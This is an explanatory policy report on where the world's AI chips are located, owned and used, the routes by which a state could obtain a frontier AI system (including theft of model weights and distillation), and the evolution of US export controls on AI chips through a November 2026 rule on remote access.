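# The concentration of AI chips in the United States and the theft of frontier AI systems by other states

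## What would another state need in order to have a frontier AI system?

A frontier AI system is one of the most capable artificial intelligence models at a given time, together with the software needed to use it. American companies make the leading ones. In November 2026 the top two were Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, according to *Our latest work*, a list of publications from the research institute Epoch AI. Most of the specialised chips for these systems are also in the United States. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 is there, and about 10% is in China. The US government has restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. It also has reason to worry that a rival might steal a finished system instead of building one. How much the concentration of chips protects against such theft depends on what else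 a state needs besides chips.

A state has a frontier AI system in the full sense when it can run the model at will, without its maker's consent. Anyone with a subscription can use an American model, but the supplier or its government can end that access. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes this as already a strategic dilemma for states that host no frontier developer, because depending on a foreign-controlled model would be a serious security exposure if AI becomes important to defending critical national infrastructure.

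### Chips, training and weights

An AI model produces its output through a very long series of multiplications and additions. An AI chip, such as Nvidia's H100 or Huawei's Ascend, is a processor that does enormous numbers of these calculations at the same time. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) puts the needs of a frontier project at tens to hundreds of thousands of chips. It gives the H100's release price as $34,000 and the power draw of a single AI chip at full load as around 1,000 watts. At those figures, a hundred thousand chips would cost $3.4 billion and draw about 100 megawatts, not counting the power needed for cooling.

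Training is the process that uses most of these chips at once. The developer feeds the model examples and repeatedly adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, to improve its outputs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines weights as the strengths of the connections between the nodes of the network. According to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), the European Union's AI Act requires safety evaluations for general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^25 operations. A single H100, at its rated peak of roughly 2 × 10^15 operations per second, would need about 160 years to do that many. Twenty thousand H100s would need three days at that peak speed, which no real training run sustains.

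Inference is running the finished model to get answers. The weights no longer change. The chips load them into memory and use them to compute a reply to the user's question. One reply takes a tiny fraction of the computing power that training took, but serving millions of users takes a lot in total.

Training produces an ordinary computer file. The Chinese model GLM 5.3 has 744 billion weights, by SemiAnalysis' count. Stored at one byte each, they take up 744 gigabytes, which fits on a one-terabyte drive. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, an H200 has 141 and a B200 has 180, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*, so ten H100s, six H200s or five B200s could hold the whole model, with a little room for its working memory. The ten H100s would cost $340,000 at their release price. American developers don't publish the sizes of their best models, which may be several times larger,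 but even then a single copy would need dozens of chips rather than tens of thousands.

The file holds the results of the developer's spending on data, engineers and computing power "in a compact, executable form", as *CloakLM* (2026) puts it. A thief can copy the file and leave the original in place, which is impossible with a chip.

### Counting chips in H100-equivalents

Chips differ so much in speed that simply counting them is misleading. Analysts therefore use the H100-equivalent (H100e), which expresses a chip's peak arithmetic speed as a multiple of one Nvidia H100's. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides the number of 8-bit operations a chip can do per second by the H100's rating, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 does about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e.

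Estimating the performance of Huawei's Ascend 910C takes more guesswork because it has no published 8-bit rating. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (Josh You, Venkat Somala and Yafah Edelman, 2025) doubles the chip's 16-bit rating to get 1,500 to 1,600 trillion operations per second. Nvidia rates the H100 at about 1,980 trillion, which makes one 910C worth 0.76 to 0.81 H100e. The totals in *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an estimate from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, imply 0.77. In practice, researchers at the Chinese developer DeepSeek found that the 910C performs 60% as well as an H100, according to *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank.

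The gap arises because H100e measures only arithmetic, which makes it a tolerable guide to who can train a model but a poor guide to who can run one. It leaves out memory, so the H100 and the H200 each count as one H100e, although the H200 holds three quarters more data and moves it over 40% faster. Nvidia's H20, a chip for the Chinese market with its arithmetic cut down to satisfy the export rules, counts as only 0.15 H100e, yet ChinaTalk judges it arguably better than the H100 at serving a finished model because it has so much memory bandwidth. The unit also leaves out software and the links that let thousands of chips work as one machine. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* argues from a hypothetical example, rather than measurements, in which two countries own chips that add up to the same number of operations. One country has modern Nvidia chips, while the other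 has about 7 million chips, more than four times as many, most of them older or weaker. The second country cannot train the next generation of frontier models because its chips fall short in numerical precision, memory bandwidth and network bandwidth. Epoch AI has since published an index of inference capacity, based on a similar idea, that includes memory and communication between chips. By that index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year in which raw computing power grew 2.6-fold.

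### Four routes

A state can train a frontier system itself, as the American developers did, but this takes a very large number of AI chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had access to the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100 chips at the end of 2025, up from about 400,000 a year earlier. That figure covers research and inference as well as training. The state also needs data, good algorithms and people who have done this kind of work before.

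Another state could rent the chips instead of owning them. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent theirs from cloud companies. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent all of Colossus 1, a data center owned by its rival xAI with the equivalent of about 300,000 H100 chips, and part of a second data center. A foreign customer can rent chips over the internet in the same way unless the law or the owner prevents it. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out that a supercomputer's location does not determine who uses it. However, the owner can cut off a customer's access.

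A third possibility is to copy a model through its outputs, a technique called distillation. The copier sends the model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. In September 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI said that China-based companies were doing this to American frontier models, as Townsend (2026) reported in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*. The copier does not need access to the weights, but it does need chips to train the copy and accounts that the developer will not detect and block.

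A state could also steal a frontier system. If it takes the weights, by hacking or through an insider, it doesn't have to train the model. Developers cannot simply keep the weights in storage, because a model earns money only while it runs. *CloakLM* describes inference as the more exposed phase because training tends to happen on tightly controlled, purpose-built clusters, while deployed copies sit on rented chips and in shared data centers. State actors are also seeking access through recruited insiders and deceptive applications for remote jobs, according to *AI Security Priorities* (2026). If a state instead steals the know-how for making a model, it avoids trial and error but still has to do the training. In one such case, a court convicted a former Google engineer in January 2026 of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets to benefit China, according to Mint's *AI national security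 threat*.

| Route | Chips | Skill | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train a system | Tens to hundreds of thousands | Very high: research, data, running large clusters | Little, and a large data center is hard to hide |
| Rent computing power | None owned; as many rented as the task takes | Very high to train, moderate to run an existing model | Little where renting is legal, more where the customer must hide who it is |
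| Copy through outputs | Enough to train the copy | High, with less original research | Moderate, over months of questioning |
| Steal the weights | About ten to a few dozen for one copy, far more to serve many users | High in espionage, moderate in AI | Very high until the file is out |
| Steal the methods | As for training | High, with fewer dead ends | High |

A state can legally download a model for free if its maker publishes the weights, and this suits many governments. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes that states without AI chips can use smaller versions that run on conventional servers. But the models available this way are rarely frontier systems. Chinese companies now lead in publishing weights, and the best Chinese models score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*.

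Every route to a frontier AI system requires chips, but the number ranges from about ten, for stealing the weights, to several hundred thousand.

### Why governments want to prevent theft

The most concrete worry is about cyber operations. According to Mint, the US Treasury Secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve held emergency briefings with the heads of Wall Street banks in the spring of 2026 about one model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. In December the NSA called unspecified discoveries by AI companies a "significant threat" to encryption, though not an immediate one. A model that can find security weaknesses is an intelligence and military asset to whichever state runs it. The Financial Times reported in the same week that security assessments had warned of potentially catastrophic misuse if state-backed hackers gained access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. It cited two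 people familiar with the matter who placed the companies' defences at or just below the third of five levels. Daily Sabah carried the story in *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, noting that Reuters could not verify it.

Governments also worry about losing their lead in AI. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, put the American lead over China at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts". If that estimate is right, a stolen model would give China roughly what its own developers would have built six to nine months later. The advantage would therefore be temporary, unless China used the model to speed up its next round of research, in which case the gain could last.

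A developer trains its model to refuse dangerous requests and runs filters on its own servers to catch what the refusals miss. Anyone who holds the weights can remove both safeguards by running the model without the filters and retraining it until it stops refusing. *The Open-Weight Paradox* makes this point about published weights, and it applies equally to stolen ones, although a thief does not have to answer for a public release.

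### The 2024 case for controlling chips

If files are so hard to guard, a government might do better to control computing power. Sastry, Heim and colleagues argued for choosing this input in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (February 2024), and gave four reasons. Computing power was detectable, because large-scale training needed thousands of chips in a building that used a lot of electricity. It was excludable, because the holder of a chip can refuse it to others, and a hacker who steals time on it loses access once the owner notices. It was quantifiable, because inspectors can count chips and look up their speeds. Finally, few firms made the chips. TSMC in Taiwan manufactured the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only ASML in the Netherlands could supply, and Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-center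 graphics processors.

Sastry and colleagues rated computing power "high" on all four counts and the alternatives much lower. Algorithms rated low on both detectability and excludability, and the paper cited the US government's failure in the 1970s to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm. A trained model rated low on detectability and only medium on excludability. They wrote that attackers could steal a model such as GPT-4 and run copies of it on relatively few chips, which would be extremely difficult to find. They concluded that regulators had to act earlier, while a model was still in development. By this argument, controlling chips could limit training but would do little to stop a thief who wanted to run one copy.

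The paper also acknowledged that some data centers might be underground or inside other industrial sites, that satellite images do not show which models a building hosts, and that controls give buyers a motive to smuggle chips and rivals a motive to make their own. Both the smuggling and the rival chipmaking have since happened. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e into China by the end of 2025, and Huawei, whose manufacturing chain is separate from Nvidia's, accounted for roughly 6% of AI chips that year. Frontier-scale data centers still cannot be hidden from satellites and power-grid monitoring, according to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that they could become harder to detect within a decade if developers learn to spread large training runs over many sites.

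Inspectors can still count chips, but the count is now a weaker guide to what a model can do. *Beyond Training* (2026) explains that developers now obtain frontier abilities partly by using more computing power when a model runs, with no additional training. Better algorithms also keep reducing the computing power that any given ability requires. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites a Stanford estimate that the price of running a model at the level of GPT-3.5, the system behind the first ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. A state with a fixed stock of chips can therefore do more with it each year, whether it trained its model or stole it.

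## How much of the world's AI computing power is in the United States?

Epoch AI's figure of 72% for the United States is based on where AI chips are located. Counting them by owner, user or manufacturer would give different results. For instance, the American company Oracle has a data center at Batam in Indonesia whose tenants are probably Chinese, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*. An Nvidia chip there counts for Indonesia by location, the United States by ownership and design, China by use and Taiwan by manufacture.

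### Where the chips are

Epoch AI released the 72% estimate in October 2026. It combines customs records with data on domestic production, so the figure of about 10% for China includes the chips that China makes itself. The count runs from 2022 to June 2026, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investor newsletter. The newsletter reports that the United States received 60% to 63% of the world's new AI computing power in each year from 2022 to 2024, about 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026. China received 18% of the chips but under 10% of the computing power, so its average chip was about half as fast as the world average.

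Most of the computing power is recent because chip sales have grown so quickly. At the latest growth rate of 2.6-fold a year, about three quarters of it dates from after 2024. Weighting each year's American share by the computing power added that year gives 72%, so the newsletter's figures are at least consistent with Epoch AI's total.

Customs records typically show what kind of product crossed a border and what it cost, so analysts have to infer how many AI chips were inside. Servers may also cross more than one border. Mexico imports servers from Taiwan, $28.4 billion worth according to S&P Global (2026), and exports servers to the United States. Mexico News Daily's *Mexico moves past Taiwan as the top AI server exporter* puts Mexico's share of American server imports in the first half of 2026 at 34.5%, just behind Taiwan's 36%. Adding up every country's imports would count some of these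 servers twice, once in Mexico and once in the United States, and so understate the American share.

An older estimate, from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (April 2025), uses public information on individual AI supercomputers rather than customs records. About 75% of the computing power in the dataset was in the United States and 15% in China. The researchers estimated that the dataset covered only 10% to 20% of the world's capacity.

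These shares look close to the customs figures partly by luck. If the United States received no more than 63% of new computing power in any year up to 2024, its share of the total in early 2025 was nearer 62% than 75%. The most likely explanation for the gap is that American companies announce their large data centers, which makes them easier to find than Chinese ones. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) used the same cluster data and treated the Chinese figures as lower bounds, since they include only verified systems and China discloses little. But the dataset also misses most American capacity, so China's true share was not necessarily above 15%. The customs estimate is the better guide to national shares because it is meant to cover the whole market.

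If the United States has 72% of the world's AI computing power and China has 10%, the rest of the world has about 18%, and most countries have none. Research at the University of Oxford found only 33 countries with data centers that could train or run AI models, and 24 with the kind of computing power needed for training, according to *Globalna AI računalna središta*, an article in the Croatian technology magazine Bug.

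### Does China's share include smuggled chips?

Epoch AI's data on who owns AI chips leaves smuggled chips out of the Chinese total. The 10% figure based on customs data probably includes at least some of them, because a smuggler has to deceive the exporting country but may still declare the goods on arrival. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. A count from Chinese records would include the $3.2 billion missing from Malaysia's. At the H100's release price, $3.2 billion would buy about 94,000 H100s, a seventh of the 660,000 H100e that Epoch AI gives as its median estimate of all smuggling into China by the end of 2025.

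According to Epoch AI, the 660,000 H100e of smuggled chips would be about a third of China's total AI computing power and about 3% of the world's. That implies totals of about 2.0 million H100e for China (660,000 × 3) and 22 million for the world (660,000 ÷ 0.03), which gives China a share of about 9%. Without the smuggled chips, China would have about 1.3 million H100e, or 6%.

Epoch AI estimates that chips equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s have been smuggled into China. A higher figure would raise China's share but not the world total, which already includes the smuggled chips because Nvidia sold them to someone before they reached China.

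| Smuggled chips counted (H100e) | China's total (H100e) | Share of 22 million |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3 million | 6% |
| 290,000 | 1.6 million | 7% |
| 660,000 | 2.0 million | 9% |
| 1.6 million | 2.9 million | 13% |

The customs figure of just under 10% fits the median estimate of smuggling much better than it fits a count with no smuggled chips. Rounding doesn't change this. If "3%" stands for anything between 2.5% and 3.5%, the world total is 19 to 26 million H100e, and China's share without smuggled chips is still only 5% to 7%. The comparison remains uncertain because the two datasets use different methods and slightly different dates, so an error of three percentage points would not be surprising.

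Both totals also agree with other estimates. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported a world total of over 15 million H100e on January 8, 2026, before the previous quarter's sales had been fully reported. Epoch AI estimates that total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, one more quarter brings 15 million to about 20 million. For China, ChinaTalk reached about 2.8 million H100e in April 2026 by two separate methods, one that added up the sources of chips and one that worked back from what Chinese models need. It attributed more than a third of this to data centers abroad, which leaves a little under 1.9 million inside China. But ChinaTalk says its total is reliable only to within an order of magnitude, so the match may be a coincidence.

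Two million H100e is not much more than the 1.7 million available to OpenAI alone. China's sites also tend to be smaller than the largest American ones. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has only 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

### Counting data centers that don't exist yet

A ranking that circulated in 2025 credited the United Arab Emirates with 23.1 million H100e, more than the whole world had at the end of that year. The number apparently came from Epoch AI's public list of computing clusters, which includes planned sites as well as working ones. Of that total, 20 million H100e are planned for 2030 in the second phase of a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, and 2.5 million are planned for 2029 in the second phase of Stargate UAE, an OpenAI project. The list's notes also describe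 Stargate UAE as part of the five-gigawatt campus, so the ranking may have counted some of the planned chips twice.

The figure of 20 million H100e is a rough guess based on the power supply and the completion date. It implies 250 watts per H100e, while AI chips at the start of 2026 needed about 670 watts, according to The Decoder's figures. The estimate therefore depends on chips becoming much more efficient, as well as on the campus being finished.

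Voronoi, a site that publishes charts, seems to have made the same mistake on a larger scale. Citing Epoch AI's dataset, it credits ten countries with operating clusters worth 79 million H100e. But the six largest clusters in that dataset, which total about 60 million H100e, are all still planned. One is a $200 billion Meta campus that Epoch AI rates as unlikely and describes as a rumor. The Federal Reserve's staff handled the same data more carefully, charting planned clusters separately from existing ones.

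### Who owns the chips and who uses them

The five hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, up from 63% at the start of 2024. This is close to the 72% located in the United States only by coincidence, because the hyperscalers have data centers abroad and other companies own many of the chips inside the country. All five hyperscalers are American, and so are other owners such as CoreWeave, which rents chips to OpenAI, and SpaceX, which acquired xAI. American companies as a group must therefore own more than 71%.

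This figure comes from a dataset that Epoch AI presented in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (April 2026). Epoch AI works out most chip sales from vendors' reported revenue, then assigns the chips to buyers using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports. The data cover chips from Nvidia, Google, AMD, Huawei and Amazon.

This method has several weaknesses. Vendors record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a company that assembles servers, so weeks or months can pass before the chip is used. Some data centers have several owners. Epoch AI cannot tell who bought a significant minority of the chips, so it puts them in a category called "Other". Smuggled chips presumably end up there, since their first buyers were outside China. That would understate China's share of ownership without affecting the hyperscalers' share.

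Ownership figures also give little information about who decides what the chips compute. Chips that OpenAI rents from Microsoft count as Microsoft's. Epoch AI therefore estimates use separately. Its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) defines use as the computing power that leading developers devote to research, training and inference. OpenAI's 1.7 million H100e would be about 8% of the world total of 22 million. Much of the rest does work that has little to do with frontier systems. Google and Meta, for example, use AI chips to choose which advertisements and posts people see. Epoch AI cannot say whether the hyperscalers devote more of their chips to cloud customers, to their own AI laboratories or to products such as advertising and content feeds.

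Chinese companies use more computing power than China has within its borders, because they also rent it from data centers abroad. ChinaTalk estimates that these rentals supplied about a fifth of their computing power in November 2026. If the chips inside China, which have about 10% of the world's computing power, supply the other four fifths, then China uses 12% or 13% of the world's total. Smuggled chips, which provide a third of the computing power inside the country, would then supply about 27% of what Chinese companies use, bringing the combined share of smuggled and rented chips to about 47%. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, likewise puts that share at almost half. Export rules and their enforcement therefore affect a large part of China's supply.

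### Who designs and makes the chips

American companies dominate chip design even more than chip ownership. Nvidia's chips provide over 60% of the world's AI computing power, and Google's and Amazon's provide much of the rest, according to Epoch AI. In the Oxford research that Bug described, over 95% of AI chips came from American companies. China was the only other country with chips from domestic companies in its data centers. Huawei is the largest Chinese designer, but Epoch AI expects it to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

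These American companies design their chips but don't manufacture them. TSMC makes most of them, mainly in Taiwan. Epoch AI tracks three inputs that leading designers need, and TSMC supplies two of them. The first is silicon wafers with the processors' circuits, which TSMC makes using its 3- and 5-nanometer processes. The second is packaging, which joins pieces of silicon and stacks of memory into a single unit by a technique called CoWoS. The third is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that sits beside the processor and feeds it data. It comes mostly from the South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung.

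Other companies build the finished chips into servers, often in Taiwan or Mexico, and ship them to the United States. China supplied 60.4% of American purchases of computer equipment in 2017 but 2% in the first half of 2026, according to Mexico News Daily. The United States controls the designs and holds most of the finished chips, but it depends on factories abroad for new chips. If production in Taiwan were interrupted, existing American data centers would keep running, but most of their growth would stop.

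### Why the chips went to the United States

American companies spent the most on AI infrastructure. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs projected the five hyperscalers would put about $764 billion into AI infrastructure and related investment in 2026, compared with about $102 billion for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance. That ratio of about 7.5 to 1 is close to the ratio of computing power in the two countries, which is a little over 7 to 1. The similarity suggests a link between spending and computing power, though some of the money goes on land and buildings and some of it goes abroad.

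The spending reflects demand. The cloud companies buy chips partly to rent to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose customers' payments help justify further orders. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn only about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together. Their lower revenue is probably both a cause and a result of having fewer chips, since a company without enough chips has to turn paying customers away. Google and Amazon also have the advantage of designing their own AI chips, many of which they install in their own data centers.

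The export rules have probably widened the American lead, but they cannot have created it. The United States already received at least 60% of new AI computing power in 2022, and the restrictions on China began only in October of that year. Nvidia's slower chips for China, such as the H20, made up about 15% of its sales while it could legally export them, according to Epoch AI. The last such period ended around April 2025, and the American share of new computing power rose to 72% for 2025 as a whole and 78% in early 2026. Hyperscaler spending also rose steeply in those years, so the timing alone doesn't show how much of the increase the rules caused.

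License applications give more direct evidence that Chinese companies would have bought more chips. ChinaTalk reports that ByteDance and Alibaba applied to put 1.12 million Nvidia H200 chips in data centers in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department office that issues export licenses, returned all the applications without acting on them. Those chips would have equaled more than half of China's stock at the end of 2025.

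Refusing to sell to a Chinese buyer matters more when chips are scarce. *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argues that chip production now limits how fast anyone can build data centers, because factories take years to expand. If Nvidia could make as many chips as it liked, refusing a Chinese buyer would reduce China's supply and leave everyone else's unchanged. Because production is limited, another customer, usually an American one, gets the chips instead, so the rules can raise the American share as well as lower the Chinese one.

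Electricity explains much less. A country needs enough of it to use a large number of chips, and the United States has connected many data centers to power. ChinaTalk cites a figure of 56 gigawatts for the expected capacity of American data centers of all kinds by the end of 2026. But China also has plenty of electricity, and Heffernan counts it among the areas where China is catching up fastest, so a shortage of power does not explain why China has so few chips. Plans for multi-gigawatt sites in the Gulf and South Korea suggest that power may matter more to where companies build next.

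### How the shares may change

Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped TPUs equivalent to about 2 million H100 chips. That is as much AI computing power as China had in total at the end of 2025.

At this rate of growth, new sales soon exceed the existing stock. If the total grows 2.6-fold again in the year to mid-2027 and the United States takes 78% of the new computing power, its share of everything sold since 2022 will rise from 72% to about 76%. This is a simple extrapolation, and changes in export rules or American spending could make it wrong. Chinese production looks unlikely to alter it soon. Epoch AI projects that Huawei's output could fall to about 1% of Nvidia's by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign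 memory, although part of that decline is due to Nvidia's own growth.

Planned data centers abroad may also make less difference than their size suggests. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the Abu Dhabi campus would have 20 million H100e in 2030. If the world's stock doubled each year from 22 million at the end of 2025, which is slower than its recent growth, it would reach about 700 million by the end of 2030, and the campus would have about 3% of it. China is harder to forecast, and the Federal Reserve's staff left it out of their chart of planned clusters because they had too little information about its projects.

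Estimates of computing power will also depend on the unit of measurement. Epoch AI's newer index of inference capacity estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when AI agents work with long documents or histories. Nvidia's Blackwell family, its latest chips in wide use, had 50% of the world's peak arithmetic speed in mid-2026 but 73% of its inference capacity by this measure, as the Russian technology site iXBT reported in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). One GB300, a recent Blackwell chip, counts as much as eight H200s on this index.

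Chinese developers can get Blackwell chips only by renting or smuggling them, according to ChinaTalk. China's share of the world's capacity to run models is therefore probably lower than its 10% share of peak speed. The size of the gap is uncertain because the index leaves out software quality. When Epoch AI checked the index against the Chinese model Kimi K3, the GB300 achieved about half the predicted output.

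## Which rules limit where American AI chips can go?

Since October 2022, selling an advanced AI chip to China has required a license from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS has rewritten the rules several times, often because chipmakers or buyers had found a legal way around them. Until November 2026, the rules also usually let a Chinese company that couldn't buy a chip rent one in another country.

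### How an export control works

BIS puts controlled products into numbered categories. One covers AI chips above certain performance limits, and a related one covers servers that contain them. The main measure is total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of trillions of operations a chip can do per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 does about 1,980 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. It does half as many operations on 16-bit numbers, which gives the same result. TPP therefore measures nearly the same thing as H100e, and it also ignores memory.

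A chip above the limits can still be sold legally, but the seller must apply for a license if the rules restrict the destination, the buyer or the intended use. BIS decides the application under a published review policy. Under a presumption of approval, the seller can expect a license unless BIS finds a reason to refuse. Under a presumption of denial, the seller can expect a refusal, and under case-by-case review, BIS can decide either way. Changing the policy can open or close a market even if the list of controlled chips stays the same.

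TSMC makes most AI chips in Taiwan, and many go to foreign customers without entering the United States. American law still applies to them under the foreign direct product rule, which covers goods made abroad with certain American technology, software or equipment. TSMC depends on American chipmaking machines and design software, so a Taiwanese company may need an American license to ship a server to Malaysia. A controlled chip stays under US jurisdiction after a manufacturer builds it into a foreign-made board or server, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

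### Closing gaps, 2022 to 2024

The October 2022 rule restricted both advanced chips and the equipment for making them. The government's reasons were mainly military. *Export Controls* (2024), a report by GAO, Congress's auditor, gives modeling nuclear explosions as an example of what such chips can do. The rule controlled a chip only if it exceeded limits on both its arithmetic performance and the speed of its links to other chips. Nvidia responded by slowing the links on its A100 and H100 and selling the results in China as the A800 and H800. The H800 kept the H100's full speed for AI arithmetic.

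In October 2023, BIS replaced the link-speed test with a limit on performance density, which is a chip's TPP divided by the area of its silicon, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) explains. Without a density limit, a buyer could get the same computing power from a larger number of small chips, each below the TPP limit. Chinese buyers were also getting chips through intermediaries, so BIS extended the license requirement to 43 countries. It also extended the requirement to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operate. BIS's stated purpose, in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), was to restrict China's ability to modernize its military with critical technologies.

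Nvidia then designed the H20 to fit the new limits. One limit was a TPP of 2,400 for chips of moderate density, and the H20's TPP is about 2,370. The rule set no limit on memory bandwidth, so Nvidia could give the H20 more bandwidth than the H100.

In December 2024 BIS restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory to China. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, a law firm's analysis, describes the aims as delaying China's development of advanced AI and impairing its domestic chip industry. Huawei needs this memory for its own AI chips. The limit applied to memory sold separately, while memory already inside an AI chip came under the rules for that chip, so Nvidia could keep selling the H20 to China.

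### Reversals in 2025 and 2026

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia by letter that it needed a license to sell the H20 to China, which stopped the sales. In July the government said it would grant the licenses, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue from those sales. Chinese regulators then discouraged companies from buying the chip. In December President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much faster H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the revenue going to the government.

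In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule that replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. BIS named Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 and nearly seven times that of the H20, whose sale the government had stopped nine months earlier. Nvidia's B200, with a TPP of about 36,000, stayed under the presumption of denial.

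The January rule also protects American buyers. The seller must certify that there is enough supply in the United States, and its shipments to China cannot exceed 50% of its shipments to American customers. Meeting these conditions does not guarantee a license. For example, BIS returned ByteDance's and Alibaba's applications for Nvidia H200s.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued guidance on the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies on May 31, 2026. The license requirement already covered foreign subsidiaries of companies headquartered in China, so a seller needed a license to supply a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore as well as its parent in Beijing. BIS has been less firm about affiliates of the companies it names individually on its restricted lists. In September 2025 it extended the restrictions to affiliates at least half owned by those companies, then suspended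 the change in November. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension through January 10, 2027.

### The November 2026 rule on renting chips

None of these changes clearly stopped Chinese companies from renting chips. Since October 2023 the rules had required a license to export chips "for an entity" with headquarters in China, but they did not say whether a chip in Malaysia was "for" the Chinese company that rented it. As a result, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top importers of AI chips as companies built data centers there to serve Chinese customers.

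The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced a rule restricting remote access to American AI technology in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). An executive order now requires federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence", according to Bureaucracy Times' *Federal Register Watch* (2026). BIS released the text on November 16, and the rule took effect on November 19. It is an interim final rule, so it already binds companies while BIS collects comments until January 19, 2027.

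The central provision is a new license requirement for chips going to data centers outside the United States. A seller needs a license if it knows that a data center will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. That group of 22 countries includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea (The Vanguard USA, *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, 2026). BIS reviews these applications case by case.

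Twelve million TPP is about 760 H100s, which would have cost $26 million at their release price. Running at peak speed, they would need about 11 weeks to reach the European Union's threshold of 10^25 operations. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the January 2025 global licensing rule would have let companies export more than twice that much without a license, but BIS never enforced the rule and has now repealed it.

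The rule's license threshold is low enough to obstruct frontier training, but a thief who rented enough chips abroad to run one copy of a stolen model would stay far below it.

A large Chinese developer might try to spread its rentals over many sites, each just under the limit. The rule counts "linked" data centers together if they share work and operate as a single system, even if the links are only digital. Unlinked sites count separately. But if rentals abroad supply a fifth of Chinese companies' computing power, and the 2 million H100e inside China supply the rest, those companies rent roughly 500,000 H100e. Keeping each site below the limit would then take more than 650 unlinked data centers, which a developer could not easily use together for one training run.

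#### Duties after the sale

Earlier rules mostly applied when chips were shipped, while the new one continues to apply afterward. If a data center in Thailand imports chips for a local bank and later rents them to Alibaba in amounts above the limit, the change of use counts as a new transfer that needs a license. WilmerHale notes that this applies even to an operator that had no part in importing the chips, and that data centers run by American companies are not exempt.

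Data centers that already serve restricted customers on a significant scale have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license if they want to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that BIS has not defined what volume is significant, though the 12 million TPP limit is a reasonable guide. The penalty is also vague, but losing access to new chips would hurt any operator trying to keep up with competitors.

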